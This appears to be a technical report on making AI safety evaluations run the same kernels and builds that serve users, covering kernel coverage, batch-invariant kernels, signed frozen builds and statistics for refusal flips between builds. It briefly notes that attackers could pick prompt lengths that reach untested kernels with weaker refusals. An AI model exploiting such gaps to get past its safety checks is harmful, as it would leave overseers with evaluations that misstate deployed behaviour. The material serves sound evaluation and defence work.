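A profiler records which kernels ran, including library kernels. The launch counts above come from NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems. Because vLLM replays recorded sequences of launches, the profiler needs an option to list each kernel in a sequence separately. The example commands from vLLM and NVIDIA both include it.

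A trace can reveal undocumented differences between builds. When vLLM compiles a model, TorchInductor normally generates the kernels for SiLU and normalisation. The trace above contains vLLM's handwritten kernels for both, which suggests that the test ran without compilation or on an older version.

The main drawback of profiling is its overhead. vLLM's guide describes Nsight Systems as low-overhead and PyTorch's profiler as medium-overhead, but warns that profiling slows the engine significantly and that ordinary users should never turn it on. Saving PyTorch profiler traces of about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 10 minutes on an H100. *KPerfIR* (2025) reports 8.2% overhead for a tool that measures events inside Triton kernels. Measuring coverage requires much less detail than that, so a tool designed for it might have lower overhead.

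A company would probably trace only samples of its traffic. Engineers can start and stop vLLM's profiler while the server is running, and NVIDIA's example for its own engine records only iterations 100 to 150.

Engineers can also estimate how often each kernel runs without tracing every batch. vLLM can log counts of its batches by their size before and after padding, and by how it replayed the recorded launches. The log doesn't include kernel names, so engineers would have to trace each type of batch once and combine those traces with the counts. The estimate would miss kernels that a library selects for other reasons, such as the length of the conversation.

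### Why do evaluations miss kernels?

Evaluation traffic often looks quite different from real traffic, and the shape of a batch helps determine which kernels run.

Testing with one prompt at a time can miss kernels that run when a server handles many users at once. By default, vLLM records launch sequences for up to 51 batch sizes: 1, 2, 4, every multiple of 8 up to 248, and every multiple of 16 from 256 to 512. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* explains that a batch uses the sequence for the smallest recorded size that fits it, and runs without one if none does. A tester who sends one prompt at a time therefore uses only the sequence for size 1 while the model generates its answer. With 100 simultaneous users, the server would use the one for size 104. Sequences for different sizes may share many kernels, but a library can choose other matrix multiplication kernels for the larger sizes.

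A tester who always sends eight prompts together would use at most four of the 51 batch sizes (8, then 4, 2 and 1 as answers finish). Real traffic uses many more because the number of simultaneous requests varies.

vLLM can compile separate versions of a model for different ranges of batch size, measured in tokens. If one version handled up to 2,048 tokens and another handled larger batches, an evaluation that sent short, one-sentence harmful requests one at a time would never run the second version, though users who paste in long documents would run it often.

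Some attention libraries, such as vLLM's Triton attention, have one kernel for reading prompts and another for generating tokens, while FlashAttention 3 uses the same routine for both. In a multiple-choice test, the model may generate only one token, which comes directly from the pass that reads the prompt. With separate kernels, such a test could include thousands of questions and never run the second one. At temperature zero, it may also skip the sorting step that random sampling needs.

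**One type of hardware.** A company may test a model on one type of GPU but serve it on two. If kernels count as distinct when their machine code differs, and half of them run only on the untested type, the evaluation can cover at most 50% of the distinct kernels, however varied its prompts are.

### How rare can an unseen kernel be?

The list of deployed kernels normally comes from a sample of requests, so it may lack some rare ones. If a kernel runs in a share p of all requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A kernel that did not appear in 10,000 sampled requests may therefore still occur in up to

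3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

of them, with 95% confidence. For a service with 100 million requests, that is up to 30,000. The true number may be zero, since this is only an upper limit.

The same formula works for all uncovered kernels together. If none of the 10,000 requests ran a kernel missing from the evaluation, at most 0.03% of all requests do. This combined limit is more useful to a safety team than a separate limit for each kernel.

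The formula assumes that requests are independent, which is often untrue because requests in the same batch share kernels. A sample of 100 batches with 100 requests each might be worth little more than 100 independent observations, which would raise the limit to 3%. A sample from one quiet hour also gives little information about peak times. Engineers should spread the sample over many servers and times of day.

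The time needed for tracing grows quickly as the limit gets tighter. At 10 minutes per 100 requests, saving full traces of 10,000 requests would take one server about 17 hours. Lowering the limit to one request in a million would require three million requests, which would take the same server about 208 days. Engineers would have to divide the work among many servers or record much less about each request.

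Rare kernels also matter more for safety than you would expect from their share of launches, because attackers choose their own prompts. If unusually long prompts run a kernel that the evaluation didn't cover, and the model refuses less often when using that kernel, an attacker can make every prompt that long.

### Covered kernels can still be wrong

A kernel can run thousands of times in an evaluation and still give wrong results on inputs that the evaluation lacked. vLLM's debugging guide describes a model whose code takes one branch if the number of tokens is a multiple of 128 and another if it is not. vLLM normally compiles one version for all batch sizes, so it may keep only one of the branches. If it keeps the first, a batch of 300 tokens may give a wrong answer without any warning, even though a batch of 256 gives the right one. An evaluation that used only multiples of 128 could therefore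 have 100% coverage by machine code and miss the fault. The strictest definition of coverage might reveal the gap, since a batch of 300 would probably have different launch settings.

Launch settings would not help with faults that depend on the numbers a kernel processes, such as the torch.compile bugs that Li and colleagues traced to extreme values. Ordinary prompts may never produce such values.

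Testers can look for faults that depend on array shape by running tests on the shapes that real models use. For Meta's chip, Zhu and colleagues collected every combination of operator, data type, array shape and other settings from ten internal models, then ran PyTorch's tests on each combination.

A company could raise its coverage without learning anything about safety. In the example above, it could run the 60 missing kernels by sending a few long, harmless documents through the server. A coverage figure for a safety evaluation should include only the kernels that ran while the server was processing the safety prompts. Harmless requests can still be useful as background load if they share batches with those prompts.

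It is unclear whether any company has published kernel coverage for a safety evaluation. The summaries of Anthropic's recent system cards give too little detail to calculate it. vLLM's developers profile selected open models every week to find changes in speed, and they publish the traces. A researcher could record which kernels run during a safety test of one of these models and compare them with the published trace, though that trace comes from a speed test and not from real users.

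## How can evaluation and deployment be made to run the same code?

A company can send its safety tests to the servers that answer users, or it can test one build and then deploy exactly that build. Either way, the tests cover the code in use only until someone updates the software or adds a new type of chip, so the company also has to decide which changes require new tests and how thorough those tests should be.

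### Testing on the production servers

The most direct method is to send the test prompts to the production endpoint, the address that receives users' requests. The prompts then go through the same engine, kernels and settings as users' requests. Nobody has to record kernels or change how the company compiles its model, and outside testers can use this method without access to the weights.

Testers still have to reach every build behind the endpoint, which is harder than it sounds. Anthropic reports that the routing error of August 2025 at first sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user's later requests tended to go to the same type of server as the first. A tester who sent 1,000 prompts in one session might have seen only correct servers. If each separate session had a 0.8% chance of reaching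 a wrong one, the chance that 100 sessions would all miss the fault was

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

A tester would need about 375 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding the error. It was also much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, so testing one route provides little evidence about the others.

The load on a server can also change a model's answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Before a release there are no users to provide this load, so testers have to simulate it. For their speed tests, Xin and colleagues replayed 600 requests from about 160 chatbot conversations, turn by turn. About 64% of the text in each prompt repeated the previous turn, so the engine could take that text from its cache. A list of unrelated one-line prompts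 would hardly use the cache. Testers could get closer to real conditions by mixing their safety prompts into replayed conversations like these.

The main drawback of testing on the production endpoint is that its safeguards are on. If a classifier blocks a request before it reaches the model, the test measures the whole product and can't show whether the model itself would have refused. Testers who want to know what the model could do without safeguards need separate access to the same servers that bypasses the filters. Attackers would value that access, so the company has to guard it closely. Sending thousands of harmful prompts from one account may also trigger the company's defences against abuse.

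### Compiling once and freezing the build

A company can also start from the other end and carry the tested files into production:

1. Engineers compile the model for a particular chip and save all the machine code in one package, together with the engine, libraries and settings.
2. They calculate a hash of the package. If anyone changes a single bit, the hash no longer matches.
3. They sign the hash with a private key, so that others can check who approved it.
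4. The evaluation team tests this package and publishes the hash with the results.
5. Each production server checks the hash and signature before it loads the package, and refuses to start if either is wrong.

Most of the tools needed to do this exist. PyTorch can compile a model ahead of time into a package, using AOTInductor, and can save the compiler's cache on one machine and load it on another. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes two programs, one for training a model and one for generating text with it, that share a single compilation. The developers did this to save 36 seconds at start-up, but an evaluation server and a production server could share files in the same way. It is unclear whether any AI company signs its compiled builds and links them to safety results.

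The closest published system comes from reinforcement learning, in which an inference engine generates answers and a training program then recalculates how probable each token was. If the two run different kernels, they get different probabilities, and training can fail. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) addresses this with an "execution contract". For each part of the model, the contract lists the kernel and version that must run, the number formats, and how the kernel divides its sums. The software compares SHA-256 hashes to check that both programs have the same contract. It also checks the installed kernels, and it rejects any GPU count for which the developers have not shown that the results stay identical.

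Jiang tested the system by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H100 GPUs. The contract increased the time per training step by 25%, from 1,225 to 1,534 seconds. Hashing added almost no time. The slowdown presumably comes from the slower kernels Jiang needed to make the results of two different programs match bit for bit. A company that runs the same engine and the same files in evaluation and deployment would not need those kernels.

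An earlier project shows how much work it takes to match two programs that don't share files. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers checked every kernel call in a training program and in vLLM until the two produced identical results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training became 2.4 times slower, and vLLM had to run in eager mode. The engineers had to maintain two copies of the model's code, and they warned that any slight change to one would break the match.

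#### Why one file is not enough

Machine code works only on the type of chip it was compiled for. Claude runs on three families of chips with different instruction sets, so Anthropic would need at least three packages. Different generations of NVIDIA GPUs generally need different machine code as well. A company could ship NVIDIA's portable PTX code instead, but then the driver on each server would translate it into machine code, and the hash would no longer identify the code the GPU executes.

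The number of GPUs that run each copy of the model also matters, because it affects how the GPUs divide the sums. A company that uses three types of chip, each with two possible GPU counts, has six packages to sign. A safety result for one does not automatically apply to the other five.

Freezing the files also doesn't fix which ones the engine uses. If the package contains one kernel for small batches and another for large ones, an evaluation at small batch sizes will miss the second. And if autotuning is on, the server may create kernels that were never in the package. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an inference engine that avoids this by keeping a fixed list of kernel configurations and rejecting anything outside it instead of tuning a new one. Operators may dislike this approach because an unexpected request then causes an error where another engine would have answered.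 But they can at least see the error, whereas a silent change of kernel would go unnoticed.

A frozen build also keeps its faults until the company approves a new build. Engines improve quickly, so a company that delays upgrading misses improvements. For example, LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes a new default method for recording kernel launches while SGLang reads prompts. It needs no compilation and prepares the recordings 3.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the older method, which relied on torch.compile. A company that upgrades gets the faster preparation but may also get different kernels, so it can't keep its old hash.

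### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which removes one reason testers and users get different results.

An ordinary fast kernel may compute a sum on one core when the server is busy and split it between two when the server is quiet, which can change the result through rounding. Suppose every addition is rounded to three significant digits. One core adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order gets 100. If two cores add two numbers each, they get 100 and 0.8, which sum to 101 after rounding. A batch-invariant kernel must use the same method however busy the server is.

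Thinking Machines explains how to do this for the three operations in a language model that add up long sums:

- **Normalisation.** One core handles each token's whole sum, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The engine compiles one configuration and uses it for every batch size. This cost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library.
- **Attention.** The kernel splits the cache of earlier tokens into pieces of fixed size. For 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 or two of 500, depending on how many cores are free. With a fixed size of 256, the pieces are always 256, 256, 256 and 232.

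To test the batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers with ordinary kernels, the most common one 78 times, and the same answer every time with batch-invariant kernels.

The 1,000 ordinary answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". If the prompt had been a harmful request that the model refuses in its first sentence, the model might well have refused in all 1,000 runs.

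#### What they cost

Thinking Machines had not optimised its kernels much, and later versions were expected to be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported a smaller slowdown in 2025, but the newest measurements are worse. *BlockLock* (2026) includes a test of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and Xin and colleagues tested both engines on larger models and several GPUs:

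| Measured by | Engine | Model and hardware | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM with its own kernels | 8 billion parameters, one GPU | 1.6 times (42 seconds against 26) |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 8 billion, one H200 | 1.34 times on average with its two faster attention libraries |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM | 8 and 14 billion | More than 2 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | 30 and 70 billion, four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
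| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | 30 and 70 billion, four H100s | 2.83 to 10.3 times |

The rows are not directly comparable. LMSYS timed a fixed set of 256 requests from start to finish, while Xin and colleagues measured the time per generated token under several kinds of traffic, up to the most the normal engine could handle. A single generation step in SGLang's deterministic mode took only 1.36 to 2 times as long as normal. The much larger figures probably come from busy periods, when slower kernels also make requests wait for one another. Xin and colleagues also have an interest in reporting large slowdowns, since they present a faster alternative. But a company with expensive GPUs would find even the smallest slowdown hard to accept for all its traffic.

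Switching the mode on only for the requests that need it doesn't prevent the slowdown. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why companies mostly use these modes for debugging and verification. LMSYS recommends its mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Some newer methods keep the fast kernels and control how the engine uses them. One way is to pad every batch to the same shape, so the engine always selects the same kernels. *BlockLock* reports that this made vLLM only 5.4% to 6.9% slower, though in batches of just four requests. *CoRun* (2026), which also uses padding, reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

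Xin and colleagues instead looked for the values that let the batch affect which kernel is chosen, such as the number of pieces attention is split into. Their software finds the smallest set of values it has to fix, then searches for fast settings. With settings tuned for each load, the engine took 4% to 17% longer per token than normal. Settings tuned for the wrong type of traffic could take 4.17 times as long as the right ones. If other groups can reproduce the small slowdowns, speed will no longer be a strong reason to keep such methods out of production.

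#### What they leave out

Xin and colleagues write the output of a model as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (the engine, its build, the GPUs and so on), T the fixed settings, and B the rest of the batch and the state of the cache. Batch invariance means that changing B leaves y the same. It does not promise anything about a change in D. Two servers with different GPUs can each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree with each other. Thinking Machines notes that a repeatable result may change with the GPU or the version of PyTorch.

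For the same reason, testers should not turn the mode on just to get stable scores. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode runs some models without torch.compile on several recent NVIDIA GPUs. An evaluation in this mode runs a different build from a service in normal mode, so a company has to use the mode for both or for neither.

The modes also do not yet work for every model. Qin and colleagues compared the complete list of token scores from two runs of the same text. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations of engine and attention library that they tested gave identical scores every time. For Gemma 3 4B, none did:

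| Deterministic mode, Gemma 3 4B | Different batches | Prompt read in different pieces | Token read instead of generated | Cached text reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

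The numbers count the pairs that matched exactly. A pair fails if a single bit differs in any score, so most of these failures would not change the model's answer, and Qin and colleagues do not call them bugs. But they show that a company has to check the mode on its own model. vLLM's documentation describes the mode as a beta version. It lists Gemma 2 among the models its developers have verified, but not Gemma 3, and lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, but not for TPUs or Trainium. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's account of a test that failed only sometimes, links to a report that the mode breaks on older NVIDIA GPUs with torch.compile or recorded kernel launches.

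Qin and colleagues point out that an engine can satisfy their definition of determinism and still give the wrong answer every time. They prove that their engine's kernels do the same operations in the same order for every batch, but the proof assumes that the Triton compiler translates those kernels correctly.

Batch invariance would still make some bugs easier to find. In Claude, approximate top-k was right at some batch sizes and wrong at others, which can't happen with a batch-invariant kernel. If such a kernel is wrong for a prompt, it is wrong at every load, so a tester who sends one request at a time is as likely to notice the error as a user at the busiest hour.

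### Comparing the new build with the old one

Since none of these methods keeps a build unchanged for long, a company needs a quick test for each new one. Kadadekar, who measured how batch size affects refusals, recommends testing refusals with the same kernels and batch settings that users get. He adds control prompts that test ordinary ability. If verdicts change as often on the controls as on the harmful requests, the new build has made answers less stable in general. If they change mainly on the harmful requests, refusals need a closer look.

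If the new build solves clearly more of the controls, it may have removed a hidden default that was limiting the model's performance. The earlier tests of dangerous capabilities may then have underestimated the model, and the company should repeat them.

Suppose a company sends the same 5,000 harmful prompts to the old and new builds before a release. The verdict is the same for 4,989 of them. Eight change from refusal to compliance, and three from compliance to refusal. If both directions were equally likely, each flip would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least eight heads in 11 tosses is

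(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 232 / 2,048 ≈ 0.113.

Eight or more flips in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is 0.23. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not show that the new build complies more often. With 11 flips, at least ten would have to go the same way for the probability to fall below 0.05.

The test is about the average, so it doesn't show that the eight new cases of compliance are acceptable. One of them may be a detailed answer to a question about weapons. Kadadekar also says that testers should report rare flips separately from the overall result. A person should read all eight pairs of answers, because automatic scorers make mistakes. At the error rate in Kadadekar's first study, only about two of the eight would be real.

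The team can then run each real flip 20 times on both builds, at different loads. If the new build complies in 11 runs and the old one in 9, the prompt was probably already a near-tie. If the new build complies in all 20 and the old one in none, engineers should look for the kernel or setting that caused the change. The team can also compare the old build with itself at two loads to see how many flips load alone causes. If it causes ten in 5,000 prompts, 11 flips from the new build are not in themselves a cause for concern.

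#### Why the prompts should be the same

As with benchmark questions, the comparison needs far more prompts if each build gets its own. Suppose the old build complies with 5% of harmful requests. With 5,000 separate prompts per build, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 5,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points.

With the same prompts for both builds, only the 11 flips contribute noise, and the standard error is about

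√11 / 5,000 ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

To get the same precision with separate prompts, the company would need about 43 times as many, or roughly 216,000 per build.

The advantage is smaller for long tasks, where many outcomes may change even when there is no fault, so testers still need to run each task several times on each build.

#### How long does the check take?

Kadadekar calls a check at the served batch setting "lightweight", and a rough calculation supports this. In one test by LMSYS, a single H100 generated about 1,250 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, even in deterministic mode. At that speed, 5,000 answers of 300 tokens would take

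5,000 × 300 / 1,250 = 1,200 seconds,

or 20 minutes. A frontier model needs many more GPUs, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens needs far longer. Even so, the cost would be tiny compared with that of serving millions of users. The slower part is likely to be the human review, which in this example covers eight pairs of answers.

### Testing after release

A check before release can miss a fault that appears only under real traffic, so some testing has to continue afterwards. Anthropic cited the routing error as an example of what its continuous quality evaluations should catch. A company could test refusals the same way by sending a fixed set of harmful prompts to its live servers every day.

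Suppose 1,000 such prompts normally produce two flips a day compared with a stored set of verdicts. If the flips are independent, ten or more in one day should happen by chance about once in 21,000 days, so engineers would have good reason to investigate. They could also read these test conversations in full, since the company's own prompts, unlike users' conversations, contain no private data.

Continuous testing finds a fault only after users have encountered it. An operator can limit the damage by giving the new build to a small share of users first and keeping the old build ready in case it has to be restored.

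#### Which changes need the full set of tests?

A full safety evaluation includes expert attempts to break the model's safeguards and long tests of dangerous capabilities, and it can take weeks. A sensible rule would reserve it for changes that alter the model's calculation on purpose, and use the short comparison for changes that should affect only rounding:

| Change | Suggested test |
|---|---|
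| New weights, fewer bits per number, or fewer experts per token | Full evaluation |
| New engine or new type of chip | Kernel checks, the short comparison and a few long tasks; full evaluation if the results differ |
| New sampling defaults or prompt template | Short comparison; full evaluation if the results differ |
| New version of the engine, compiler or driver, or new batch limits | Kernel checks and the short comparison |
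| Memory or network settings that cannot affect the output | None |

Software could apply part of this rule automatically, along the lines of Jiang's execution contract, which has separate hashes for the logical model, for every choice that can affect the numbers, and for settings that developers have shown don't affect the output. If only the settings hash changed, the company could deploy without new tests. A change in the second hash would trigger the short comparison, and a change in the logical model's hash would trigger the full evaluation. The rule would need exceptions, because a switch to fewer bits might change only the second hash and so trigger only the short comparison. Engineers would also have to add sampling and prompt templates to the contract if it left them out.

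#### Is it disproportionate to retest every build?

Some engineers would object to a stricter rule requiring a full evaluation of every build. Kadadekar favours testing but comes close to their view. He considers the risk from batching real enough to check but too small to dominate engineering work, and recommends that companies test any reduction in the number of bits first.

There is a strong practical case against fully evaluating every build. A company that updates its engine every two weeks on three types of chip produces 78 builds a year. If each full evaluation took one week, the company would need 78 weeks of testing every year, mostly to find differences that rounding would explain. The experts doing this work could instead look for new jailbreaks, which threaten every build.

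A strict rule could also keep dangerous code in use. When Anthropic found the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, it rolled back the change. If every change of build had required a week of tests, users would have had the faulty version for another week. Any rule should therefore let a company return immediately to a build it has already tested.

Safety tests are still necessary, and even the short comparison has to include harmful requests, because harmful compliance can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes, as it did in *SafeStart*.

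But a full evaluation is a poor tool for finding compiler faults. A direct test of top-k would have been more likely to catch the one that affected Claude, and Anthropic could have run it on every update.
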